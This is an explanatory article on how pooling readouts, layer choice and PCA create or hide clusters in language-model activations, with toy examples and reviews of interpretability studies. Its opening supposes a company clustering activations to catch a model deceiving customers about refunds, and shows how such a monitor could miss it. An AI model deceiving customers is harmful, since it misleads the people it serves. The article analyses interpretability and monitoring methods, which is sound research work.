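# How pooling, layer choice and dimensionality reduction create or hide clusters in neural activations

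## From a set of texts to a picture of clusters

Cluster analysis sorts objects into groups that were not defined in advance. Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, apply it to the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. They run a collection of texts through the model, record those numbers, reduce them to one list, or vector, per text, and use an algorithm to group similar vectors. Then they look at what the texts in each group have in common, and often conclude that the model itself organises its material that way. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) clustered the internal vectors of individual words in seven models and called each resulting cluster an "encoded concept", a term that reflects this interpretation.

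The question matters because people want to understand and supervise models by looking inside them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, hoped that reverse-engineering a model's computations would help explain present safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. Suppose a company groups internal vectors to catch its model deceiving customers. If the groups follow subject matter, the alarm goes off when the model summarises a novel about a con man, and stays silent when the model gives a false answer about a refund. Even a correct reading of the vectors may give less control than it seems to. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, could predict rather well from the internals of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, how settled it was on its next move in a grid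 game. Yet when they pushed those internals toward a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as after a random push of the same size. (They add that other interventions might work better.)

### What an activation is

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model first looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer adds something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*, or hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, each activation has 2,880 numbers.

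A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each addition preserves what came before and refines it, though Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete earlier material by writing its negative. They also think that the stream at one token often carries information about other tokens, so an activation at the word "coins" can represent much more than the meaning of that word.

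GPT-type models use *causal attention*, in which the attention output at position *i* depends only on the activations at positions 1 to *i* (*Thinking Outside the Box*, 2026). If two texts share their first ten tokens, their activations at those tokens are therefore identical in every layer, however differently the texts continue. Only the final token's activation can depend on the whole text.

A 40-token problem produces 960 activations in a model with 24 layers. If the vectors are as long as those of gpt-oss-20b, these activations contain nearly 2.8 million numbers in total, while a point on a scatter plot has only two.

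### Four problems, two correct groupings

A very small dataset is enough to show what can happen on the way down from millions of numbers to two.

| | Procedure: list the cases | Procedure: solve an equation |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic: money** | In how many ways can 5-cent and 10-cent coins make 20 cents? | A notebook costs 3 dollars more than a pen. Together they cost 11 dollars. What does the pen cost? |
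| **Topic: geometry** | How many different rectangles with whole-number sides have an area of 12? | A rectangle is 3 cm longer than it is wide. Its perimeter is 22 cm. How wide is it? |

The coin problem and the whole-number rectangles each require listing three cases. The pen and the long rectangle both reduce to 2*x* + 3 = 11, so both answers are 4. These four problems can be sorted by topic, into money and geometry, or by solution method, into the two pairs above. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between what a problem is about and the reusable solution pattern that a model executes. It gives case enumeration and isolating one variable as patterns that cut across topics.

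Both ways of sorting the problems are right. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that a set of objects can usually be divided into real categories in many ways, and takes social class as an example. Marx defined classes by who owns the means of production. Others have used occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. Each definition picks out something real, and the choice of variables largely determines which classes an analysis can find. So if the activations of the four problems group by topic, differences of topic were larger than differences of procedure in the vectors the researcher built, under the distance the researcher chose. The model may still distinguish the procedures, just as it may still distinguish the topics if the activations group by procedure. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) suggests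 that a clustering that departs from the existing labels may be of more scientific interest than one that reproduces them.

### The steps of an analysis

Okcu and colleagues also ran a cluster analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using nearly every step of the usual procedure. The model moved through a maze drawn in text, with a key to collect and a locked door to pass, and reasoned at length before each move. They wanted to know what kinds of internal state occur along the way, so they treated each sentence of the reasoning as a separate text, which gave them 153,622 texts.

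A sentence has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the researcher needs a *readout*, a rule that reduces them to one vector. Okcu and colleagues used *mean pooling*, which averages the activations over all the sentence's tokens. A *last-token readout* would have kept only the activation at the final token. They also had to pick a layer, and chose layer 15. This gave them one vector of 2,880 numbers for each sentence.

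The next step is to choose a scaling and a distance measure. A clustering algorithm needs a measure of similarity, usually straight-line distance, and rescaling the vectors changes that distance. Here the researchers took a sample of 25,000 sentences, compressed each vector to 100 numbers, and then scaled it to length one, so that only its direction affected the comparison.

They then grouped the vectors into twelve clusters using a version of k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a preset number of groups. Many papers then plot the vectors in two dimensions, often with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours.

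Okcu and colleagues compared their clusters with independent labels for each sentence's function, such as reading the maze or working out a move. The agreement was 0.131 on a scale where 0 means the two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 means they match completely. The researchers therefore numbered the clusters instead of naming them.

The compression to 100 numbers used *principal component analysis* (PCA), and the four problems show how it works. Suppose that after readout and choice of layer each problem is a vector of just two numbers (the values are invented):

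- coins: (0, 0)
- pen: (0, 3)
- whole-number rectangles: (4, 0)
- long rectangle: (4, 3)

The first number differs with topic and the second with procedure. In real activations, a difference of topic may instead be spread over thousands of coordinates, and PCA is used partly to find such directions. The first principal component (PC) is the direction along which the points have the greatest *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. The second PC is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In this example, the mean along the first coordinate is 2 and every point lies 2 away from it, so the variance is 4. Along the second, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25. The two coordinates do not vary together, so the PCs are the coordinates themselves. The total variance is 6.25, of which the first PC explains 4/6.25, or 64%, and the second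 36%.

With more coordinates, the calculation uses the covariance matrix, a table of how each coordinate varies with every other. Each PC has an eigenvalue, which is the variance along that direction. The share of variance explained is the sum of the eigenvalues kept divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Okcu and colleagues kept 77.84% with their 100 PCs, so they discarded more than a fifth of the variance before running k-means. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* gives 70% to 95% as the usual range for such a cut-off, though it also cites a strong objection to choosing components this way except in early exploration.

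A direction that accounts for a large share of the variance is not necessarily important. If we plot the four problems along their first PC alone, the coins and pen problems fall on the same point. The plot keeps 64% of the variance but doesn't show procedure at all. Halving the first number in every vector, as a change of scaling might, reduces the variance along it from 4 to 1. The first PC then captures procedure, with 69% of the total variance, so a plot along it shows procedure and hides topic.

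### Three things called a cluster

Hennig observes that statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster, and that most papers proposing a new clustering method do not give one. Work on activations uses the word in at least three senses.

A cluster can be a dense region of points surrounded by emptier space, one group in a *partition* (an algorithm's division of all the points into groups), or a blob that a person sees in a plot. These often coincide, which is probably why people use the same word for all three, but they don't always. For example, k-means will divide a perfectly even cloud of points into twelve groups if it is set to find twelve, even though the cloud has no dense regions.

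The two senses of "cluster" give very different results for the maze sentences. Besides k-means, Okcu and colleagues tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves the points outside them unassigned. It classed 77.1% of the sentence vectors as noise, whereas k-means assigned every sentence to one of twelve clusters. The researchers preferred k-means partly for this full coverage, which is reasonable when counting how often each kind of state occurs. But their twelve clusters are regions of a divided space, not separate dense groups. The "encoded concepts" of Sajjad and colleagues are also parts of a partition. Two standard methods for finding the right number of clusters gave them no reliable answer, so they chose 1,000 per layer by judgement, and report that their results did not depend much on the number.

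If clusters are defined as visible blobs, they depend partly on the viewer. Hennig reviews experiments in which people grouped points on a flat page. Most looked for crowded areas or familiar shapes, but they varied considerably. He also describes a favourite textbook picture, a ball of points with a wide ring of points around it. Nearly everyone is supposed to see two clusters, and k-means fails to find them. But the largest distances are between points on opposite sides of the ring, so anyone who wants the members of a cluster to be close together has good reason to reject the ring as a cluster. Plots of activations are harder still to interpret, because the page shows two dimensions out of thousands and a gap between two blobs may come from the drawing method.

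### Scoring a grouping

Researchers use two kinds of score to avoid relying on impressions alone. One measures how well a grouping fits the distances between the points, and the other measures how well it agrees with a second grouping.

The *silhouette score* is of the first kind. For a single point, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score, as scikit-learn's *Clustering* defines it (scikit-learn is a widely used software library, and this is a page of its manual), is

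*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the score of a whole grouping is the average over its points. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero for clusters that overlap.

If we group by topic, the coin problem at (0, 0) shares its group only with the pen problem, at distance 3, so *a* = 3. The two geometry problems are at distances 4 and 5, so *b* = 4.5 and *s* = (4.5 − 3)/4.5, or 0.33. The other three problems give the same value by symmetry. If we group by procedure instead, *a* is 4 and *b* is the average of 3 and 5, also 4, so the score is 0. But halving the first number in each vector again lowers the topic score to −0.07 and raises the procedure score to 0.39, even though the problems and the model are the same. The score also favors compact, rounded clusters, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so it would underrate the ring around the ball.

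The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) compares two groupings without using distances. It is based on how many pairs of objects the groupings agree on, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. Four problems make six pairs. The topic and procedure groupings never put the same pair together, but both separate the coins from the long rectangle and the pen from the whole-number rectangles. They agree on two of the six pairs, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.33.

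Some agreement would arise by luck, and the adjustment removes it. In the notation of *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025),

ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what unrelated groupings with the same cluster sizes would reach on average. There are three ways to split four problems into two pairs. One of them is the topic grouping itself and agrees with it on all six pairs; the other two agree with it on two pairs each. The average is 5/9, or 0.56. The ARI of topic against procedure is therefore (0.33 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), which comes to −0.5.

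Two correct groupings of the same four problems thus agree less than chance. The ARI is so far below zero only because the set is so small. With 25 problems of each kind instead of one, it is about −0.01, which is typical of unrelated groupings. The ARI against topic labels would therefore be near zero whether the activations were perfectly sorted by procedure or the clusters were arbitrary.

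## Choosing the readout: averaging tokens or taking the last one

At any one layer, a text of *T* tokens has *T* activations, *h*₁ to *h*_T. The two common readouts turn them into a single vector like this:

mean pooling: *v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T) / *T*

last-token readout: *v* = *h*_T

Averaging the tokens' activations and taking only the last token's activation give vectors with quite different contents. But the vectors have the same length, so a reader can't tell from a finished plot which method the researcher used.

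In an average, every token has the same weight, 1/*T*. Whatever the model represents at nearly all tokens, such as the language, the subject, or a formal or chatty style, keeps its full strength. Anything it represents at only a few tokens shrinks in proportion to their share of the text. The opening sentence of the pen problem makes up a large part of the average, but because attention is causal, its activations cannot depend on the question that follows.

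The last activation can depend on the whole text. But the model computes it to predict the next token, so it may hold a lot about what should follow and little about earlier details that no longer matter. It also includes the starting vector of the final token. All four example problems end in a question mark, but in a mixed collection, texts ending in a question mark and texts ending in a full stop could form two clusters just because their final tokens differ.

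### The same activations, opposite clusters

Suppose each of the four problems is 100 tokens long and only two coordinates matter (the values are again invented). The first coordinate is higher by 1 at every token of the geometry problems. The second is higher by 5 in the problems that need an equation, but only at the last five tokens, once the model has processed nearly all of the question.

Averaging leaves the topic offset at 1, since all 100 tokens carry it. Only 5 tokens carry the procedure offset of 5, so averaging reduces it to 5 × 5/100, or 0.25. At the last token, the topic offset is still 1 and the procedure offset is 5.

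| Problem | Mean pooling | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pen | (0, 0.25) | (0, 5) |
| Whole-number rectangles | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Long rectangle | (1, 0.25) | (1, 5) |

When we average the tokens, topic outweighs procedure by 4 to 1, and k-means with two clusters will separate money from geometry. The silhouette score is 0.75 for grouping by topic and −0.36 for grouping by procedure. At the last token, procedure outweighs topic by 5 to 1, and k-means will separate listing from solving. Grouping by topic now scores −0.39 and grouping by procedure 0.80. Two researchers studying the same layer of the same model on the same problems could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how it organises them, just because they chose different readouts.

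More generally, an offset of size *p* at *k* of the *T* tokens has size *pk*/*T* in the average, so for a fixed *k* it shrinks as the text gets longer. If the same five tokens carry procedure, the procedure offset is 1 in a 25-token problem, equal to the topic offset, but only 0.05 in a 500-token problem. The same model's activations might therefore group by procedure in a collection of very short problems and by topic in a collection of long ones. If lengths vary within one collection, the equation problems will spread out along the procedure direction by length.

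### Noise

Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to topic or procedure, such as the particular word at each position. Averaging reduces this variation. If it is independent from token to token with a standard deviation of σ, its standard deviation in the average of *T* tokens is σ/√*T*.

If σ = 2 in the example, the topic offset of 1 at the last token is half the size of the noise, and the procedure offset of 5 is 2.5 times its size. Averaging 100 tokens cuts the noise to 0.2, so topic is now five times the noise and procedure 1.25 times, which makes topic ten times clearer than at the last token and procedure half as clear. In general, averaging *T* tokens multiplies the signal of a feature present at *k* of them by *k*/*T* and the noise by 1/√*T*, so the signal-to-noise ratio changes by a factor of *k*/√*T*. A feature gains from averaging if it is present at more than √*T* tokens,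 which means more than 10 tokens out of 100 or 20 out of 400.

That is the favourable case. Tokens in one text share a context, and attention moves information between them, so their noise is unlikely to be independent. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*T*)

and it never falls below ρσ², however long the text is. A correlation of just 0.1 would leave the 100-token average with noise of 0.66 instead of 0.2.

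Averages of short texts are noisier and give more weight to any single odd token. The odd token is usually the first one, which in many models contains a massive activation, an extremely large value that depends little on the text.

### What averaged vectors grouped by in 2020

An early study of clusters in averaged activations, *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020), shows some of these effects. Aharoni and Goldberg took 10,000 English sentences, 2,000 each from film subtitles, EU legislation, European Medicines Agency documents, software manuals and translations of the Koran. They averaged each sentence's activations at the final layer and grouped the results with a Gaussian mixture model, a relative of k-means that lets clusters overlap and differ in shape. They scored each grouping by its purity, the share of sentences that come from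 the most common source in their cluster.

With five clusters, BERT vectors reached a purity of 87.7%, although the algorithm used no information about the five sources. Averages of word2vec vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context, reached 54%.

The sentences that were put in the wrong cluster had 11.6 tokens on average, compared with 20.5 for the whole collection. Aharoni and Goldberg attribute this to short sentences containing less information. The noise calculation also implies that short sentences should be misplaced more often, because an average over 12 tokens has about a third more noise than one over 20.

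The misplaced sentences also suggest what an average picks up. The cluster for software manuals contained 597 sentences from other sources, and more than half of them included numbers. One was a heading from the Koran, "(Command of Prostration # 1)". The subtitles cluster contained 372 sentences from other sources, including the medical sentence "What is Avonex?" Of these, 61% had a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. The misplaced sentences seem to have been grouped by format or style rather than subject. Since the five sources differ in subject, style and format, we can't work out from the 88% purity how much each contributed. None of the labels described what the model was doing with a sentence, so the study could not have found a grouping by procedure.

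BERT's attention runs in both directions, so each activation can depend on the entire sentence. GPT-2 uses causal attention, which excludes later tokens, and clustering its averaged activations gave a purity of just 38%. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that causal models may have done worse because they lack this later context. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's purity rose to 70% when they applied PCA to the same averages before clustering. PCA only removes information, so much of what separated the sources must already have been in the averages.

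### Nineteen readouts compared

Researchers have typically used one readout without trying others. In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 readouts, holding everything else constant. For each of 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity, planning and hedging, Agarwal gathered passages with and without the concept, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal then ran the passages through three base models (models not further trained as chat assistants).

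The score came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled vectors to tell the two kinds of passage apart. Agarwal trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the passages, let it score the remaining fifth, and rotated until every passage had a score. The measure of success is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one passage with the concept and one without, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the first a higher score:

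AUROC = P(score of a passage with the concept > score of a passage without it)

Suppose two passages with the concept score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. The passage with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

These are the averages over the 17 concepts for some of the readouts:

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | All three |
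|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four chunk averages | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Plain average | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.766 |
| One token chosen at random | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first token is useless because it is a fixed start marker with nothing before it, so under causal attention its activation is the same for every passage. More surprisingly, a token picked at random did as well as the last one. In Llama, however, the last token did better than the plain average.

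The winning readout divides the passage into four chunks, averages each, and averages the four results. If the chunks are exactly equal in size, this is the plain average. By the published formula, the last chunk can be at most three tokens shorter than the others, which hardly matters in a passage of 300 tokens. Yet the two readouts' scores differ by 0.010, more than the 0.006 between the plain average and the last token. Agarwal also lists two readouts with an identical formula, the activation at the first token, which score 0.50 and 0.66. The formulas probably don't describe exactly what the code computed, so a difference of 0.01 in this table is weak evidence that one readout is better. The rankings across all combinations of concept and model are better evidence. The plain average had a mean rank of about seventh of the 19 readouts, and the last token about thirteenth.

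Averaging across concepts also obscures where the readout matters. Six concepts were so easy that average scores exceeded 0.90. Academic tone, for example, was tested by comparing scientific abstracts with Reddit posts, which also differ in subject. On moderately difficult concepts, such as toxicity and frustration, the best readout scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token.

Another five concepts, including hedging and causation, scored around 0.4 or not much better. For these, the passages without the concept were made by removing or replacing the relevant words in the passages that had it, so each pair differed at only a few tokens. Averaging dilutes such small differences, and Agarwal concludes that the models hardly represent them at the chosen layers. But scores of 0.4 are odd, because guessing gives 0.5. One possible cause is that some near-identical passages with opposite labels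 were split between the training and test sets, which would train the probe to give the wrong answer. If so, the results for these five concepts are weak evidence for or against either readout.

### Why a probe's score doesn't predict the clusters

A probe can use any direction that separates its labels, however small the differences along it, whereas a clustering algorithm has no labels and relies on distances that combine differences across all coordinates. In the averaged vectors of the 100-token example, the procedure coordinate is either 0 or 0.25. A probe trained on procedure would rank the problems perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but k-means would still group them into money and geometry, with an ARI of −0.5 against procedure.

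Noise widens the gap between the probe and k-means. Suppose the averaged vectors have 2,880 coordinates, like those of gpt-oss-20b, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Noise alone would put two texts about 15 apart, and a topic offset of 1 in one coordinate would add only 0.03 to that distance. The probe can learn to ignore the other 2,879 coordinates, but k-means weights them all equally. Agarwal's comparison is therefore evidence about which readouts retain a concept, not about whether the concept is large enough to shape the clusters.

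### Where the last token holds up

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also used labelled probes, and got a more favourable result for the last token. They gave three instruction-tuned models text without chat formatting. For truthfulness, each text was a question followed by a true or false answer, and they averaged only the answer's tokens. The last-token readout had an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.969. Averaging lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016, a significant loss in two of the three models. For sentiment in Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, averaging raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

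They suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review. But a true answer and a false one may share most of their words, and often only the complete answer shows which it is. For truthfulness, an average therefore mixes the informative activations with many that came too early to be informative. This fits the *k*/√*T* rule reasonably well.

The disagreement with Agarwal is smaller than it seems and has several possible sources. Agarwal's concepts are mostly matters of style or content spread through several hundred tokens, while Sadeghi and Becker's answers are short and end where the statement ends. The models were also trained differently, and Agarwal read Llama at its final layer, while Sadeghi and Becker read it a little before the middle. No one has varied these factors one at a time. The comparison of truthfulness with sentiment is cleaner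 because it used the same models, layers and method for both. In that comparison, the better readout depended on where in the text the evidence was.

Differences between models can be much larger without a probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) measured how closely the distances between the vectors for colour descriptions such as "dull teal" match the distances between the colours as people perceive them. Their score is near 0 when the two patterns are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With mean pooling, the best layer scored about 0.2 in all five models. Using the last token instead lowered the score from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.03 in the smaller of two Gemma models, but raised it from 0.21 to 0.24 in Llama and from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen.

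These descriptions average only about two words, so dilution is unlikely to be the reason. Loyola and colleagues suspect that token position or prompt format at the end of a sequence is responsible, and they treat the last token as a poor default. In Qwen, the high score came from layer 0, before any attention, so the vector represented only the final token, which may be enough for a name like "dark green". Clustering uses the same kind of distances as this score, so a readout that works in one model may fail badly in another.

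Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage for averaging in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. They tried to locate the step at which an AI agent's failed attempt at a task had gone wrong, scoring each step by how weakly its vector lined up with a few main directions of variation in a collection of unlabelled steps. With averaged vectors from Qwen3.5-9B, the top-scoring step was the right one in 39% of cases on one benchmark, against 29% with last-token vectors. Across four benchmarks and two models, averaging did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. They explain the difference by saying that the state at the final token "mostly reflects what comes next". However, they seem to have kept the layer and directions they had tuned on averaged vectors, which would have favoured averaging.

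### Averaging what the model writes

So far, the activations came from text that the model read. A researcher can also pool activations over the text that the model generates in response. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They recorded 128 generated tokens per caption and used the same two formulas, where *h*₁ to *h*_T are now the final-layer activations of the generated tokens.

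They judged each readout by how closely the similarities between the captions' vectors matched the similarities between the corresponding images, as measured by a separate image model. Averaging over the generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single generated token and 0.18 for the average over the prompt. Within the prompt, averaging did no better than the best of the later tokens. Causal attention is a likely reason, because the early prompt tokens come before most of the caption and their activations can't depend on what follows, while activations at the generated tokens can depend on the complete caption.

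Wang and colleagues also ran k-means separately on the language vectors and on the image vectors, with 10, 20 and 50 clusters, and computed the ARI between the two groupings. This is closer to the practice under discussion than any probe score:

| Readout | Average ARI with image clusters |
|---|---|
| Average over generated tokens | 0.095 |
| Last token of the caption | 0.045 |
| Average over the caption | 0.040 |
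| Last generated token | 0.006 |

For the caption, the two readouts perform almost equally well. For the generated text, the choice makes a very large relative difference, though even the best agreement is weak. The last generated token does so badly probably in part because the researchers stopped the model after 128 tokens, regardless of where it was in the text. In an example they print, the text breaks off after "Now", the first word of a new paragraph. There is little reason to expect the activation at that point to represent the caption's subject, a power station in Dublin.

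Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging helps only by cancelling noise. They added random noise to the averaged vectors, which lowered the alignment when each caption was compared with its own image but had no such effect after they shuffled the images. This rules out the possibility that smooth vectors align better with anything at all, but averaging could still be clearing noise from a real signal, which would produce the same pattern. They prefer the explanation that different tokens carry complementary information. In support, they found that mixing the averages from the first, middle and final thirds of a response did better than any one third, and that mixing descriptions of different parts of an image did better than any single description. Averaging may well both cancel noise and combine complementary information.

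Generated text can help with the question of topic and procedure. Wang and colleagues asked the model to solve their mathematics problems so that the activations would reflect the solution process as well as the wording of the question. When a model works through the coin problem, it lists cases for much of its answer, so procedure is present at many tokens instead of five, and averaging no longer dilutes it. But the topic is still present, and solutions to counting problems may share phrases such as "case 1" that would group them on wording alone.

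### Which last token?

Chat models add a further choice because the software wraps each user message in a template of fixed marker tokens, including one or more after the message that signal the assistant's turn. The last token of the input is then the same for every prompt and starts with the same vector, so any difference between prompts at that position must come from what the layers have added.

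*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template. The researchers located one cluster of harmful instructions that the model had refused and another of harmless instructions that it had accepted. Then they looked at which cluster the mishandled instructions fell into, both the harmful ones that the model had accepted and the harmless ones that it had refused.

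At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model had accepted lay with the other harmful requests. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request, so the same request lay with the harmless ones, which the model had also accepted. Both activations can depend on the entire instruction, since one token ends it and the other comes after it. The researchers did not find the grouping by harmfulness at the neighbouring positions they tried.

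This is the same pattern as in the 100-token example, but in a real model. Information about the text's subject is at one position, and information about what the model will do with the text is a few tokens later. However, the researchers used labels to define their two reference clusters, so an algorithm without labels might not find the same groups. "We used the last token" is also an incomplete description of a method, because it can refer to either position depending on whether the software applied the template.

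### Matching the readout to the question

To study what texts are about or how they are written, researchers should normally average over the texts' own tokens, excluding the start marker and the template, because these features are present throughout. Averaging is a weak test for procedure, since averaged prompts would be expected to group by topic even if the model represents procedure strongly at the end of each prompt.

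The last token of the full input, including the template, is the natural choice for studying what the model is about to do, such as refuse or choose a method. The last token of the instruction itself is a better candidate for studying how the model has interpreted the instruction's content. In both cases it makes sense to try a few neighbouring positions and more than one model, because single tokens were erratic in the colour study.

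Pooling over the solution is better than pooling over the prompt for studying what a model does while it works on a problem. Okcu and colleagues did something similar by averaging each sentence of the model's reasoning separately. If earlier work suggests where a feature appears, averaging over just those tokens keeps the feature at full strength and still removes some noise. In the example, averaging the final five tokens leaves the procedure feature at 5 and cuts independent noise from 2 to 0.9.

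## Choosing the layer

After choosing a readout, a researcher still has one vector for each text at every layer, and a model like Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. The same texts can form different groups at different layers.

Each layer adds to the activation. At layer 0, an average over tokens reflects which words a text contains but not their order, and a last-token readout would give the same vector for all four example problems because they all end in a question mark. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, and the last layers tend to add the information the model needs to predict the next token.

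Suppose the last-token activations of the four problems differ in only two coordinates (the values are invented). By layer 4, attention has added 3 to the first coordinate of the geometry problems. The second coordinate depends on the answer the model is about to give, and later layers keep adding to it.

| Layer | Topic offset | Answer offset | Silhouette, grouped by topic | Silhouette, grouped by answer |
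|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 0.39 | −0.07 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 | −0.31 | 0.68 |

The topic offset never shrinks, so a probe could still recover the topic perfectly at layer 30. But k-means would now group the problems by answer, because the difference between answers has become three times as large.

In these four problems, grouping by answer is the same as grouping by procedure, because the coins and the whole-number rectangles both have the answer 3 and the two equation problems both have the answer 4. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 might conclude that the model organises problems by solution method, when the activations just reflect whether it is about to write "3" or "4". Distinguishing these explanations would require problems that share a procedure but have different answers.

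### Subjects early, answer letters late

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a shift of this kind in real models. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with up to 200 questions per subject. They ran six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on these questions and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in every layer. Each prompt contained zero, one, two or five solved examples before the question. They also tested *fine-tuned* versions of the models, which they had trained further on a separate set of MMLU questions. The prompts for these versions contained no solved examples.

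Their clustering algorithm looks for peaks of density, so it doesn't need a number of clusters in advance. It first estimates the *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ. This was between 4 and 22 in most layers, although the vectors have thousands of coordinates. The algorithm then estimates the density around each point:

density = *k* / (*N* × *V*)

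Here *k* is 16, *N* is the number of points, and *V* is the volume of a ball that just reaches the point's 16th nearest neighbour, calculated in the intrinsic dimension. Each local maximum of density starts a cluster, and every other point joins the cluster of the nearest point of higher density. Some peaks are only accidents of sampling, so the algorithm merges two neighbouring peaks if one isn't significantly higher than the lowest dip between them.

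With five examples in the prompt, the clusters in the early layers of Llama-3-8B matched the 57 subjects with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of up to 0.82. At layer 4, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject per cluster. Related subjects were also near each other, such as statistics and computer science, or anatomy and medicine. Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27, and some large clusters mixed many subjects.

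When the prompt included examples, the number of density peaks in Llama-3-8B fell from 60–70 to 10–20 past the middle of the model. In the fine-tuned models, most of the questions in these later layers were in four or five large clusters, which corresponded to the answer letter (A, B, C or D).

| Model | Best ARI with subjects (five examples) | Late-layer ARI with answer letters (fine-tuned) | Accuracy (fine-tuned) |
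|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 78.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.20 | 62% |

The ARIs with answer letters look low, but this may be mainly because the models get many questions wrong. Suppose a model's activations are perfectly sorted by the letter it is about to give, while the labels are the correct letters. If the four letters are equally common, the model's accuracy is *p*, and its errors are spread evenly, the ARI is

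((4*p* − 1)/3)²

For the three accuracies in the table, this gives 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24, not far above the measured values. The late clusters may therefore follow the models' own answers quite closely. (One caption in the appendix describes the labels as the model's predicted letters, in which case this explanation would not work.)

Activations sometimes grouped by answer without fine-tuning. In the later layers of Llama-3-70B, examples in the prompt were enough to produce an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40 between the clusters and the answer letters. In the two smaller models in the table, prompts with examples gave an ARI below 0.05, even though the models answered about as accurately as their fine-tuned versions. A model can evidently choose the right letter without its activations forming a separate dense group for each letter.

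These results concern grouping by MMLU subject, which is a topic, and by answer letter, which is an output. They do not show whether the activations at any layer group by procedure, such as recalling a fact or solving an equation.

### Shared text in the prompts

The subject clusters may have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompts named the question's subject and used examples from it. Doimo and colleagues show one of their two-example prompts in their conference slides. Its first line introduces multiple-choice questions "about abstract algebra". Two solved algebra questions come next, then an unsolved one followed by "Answer:".

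The examples came from a part of MMLU that has exactly five questions per subject, so a prompt with five different examples from its own subject had to use all of them. All the abstract algebra prompts therefore had the same first line and the same five solved questions, though perhaps in a different order. Otherwise, they differed only in the final question. No prompt from another subject contained any of those examples.

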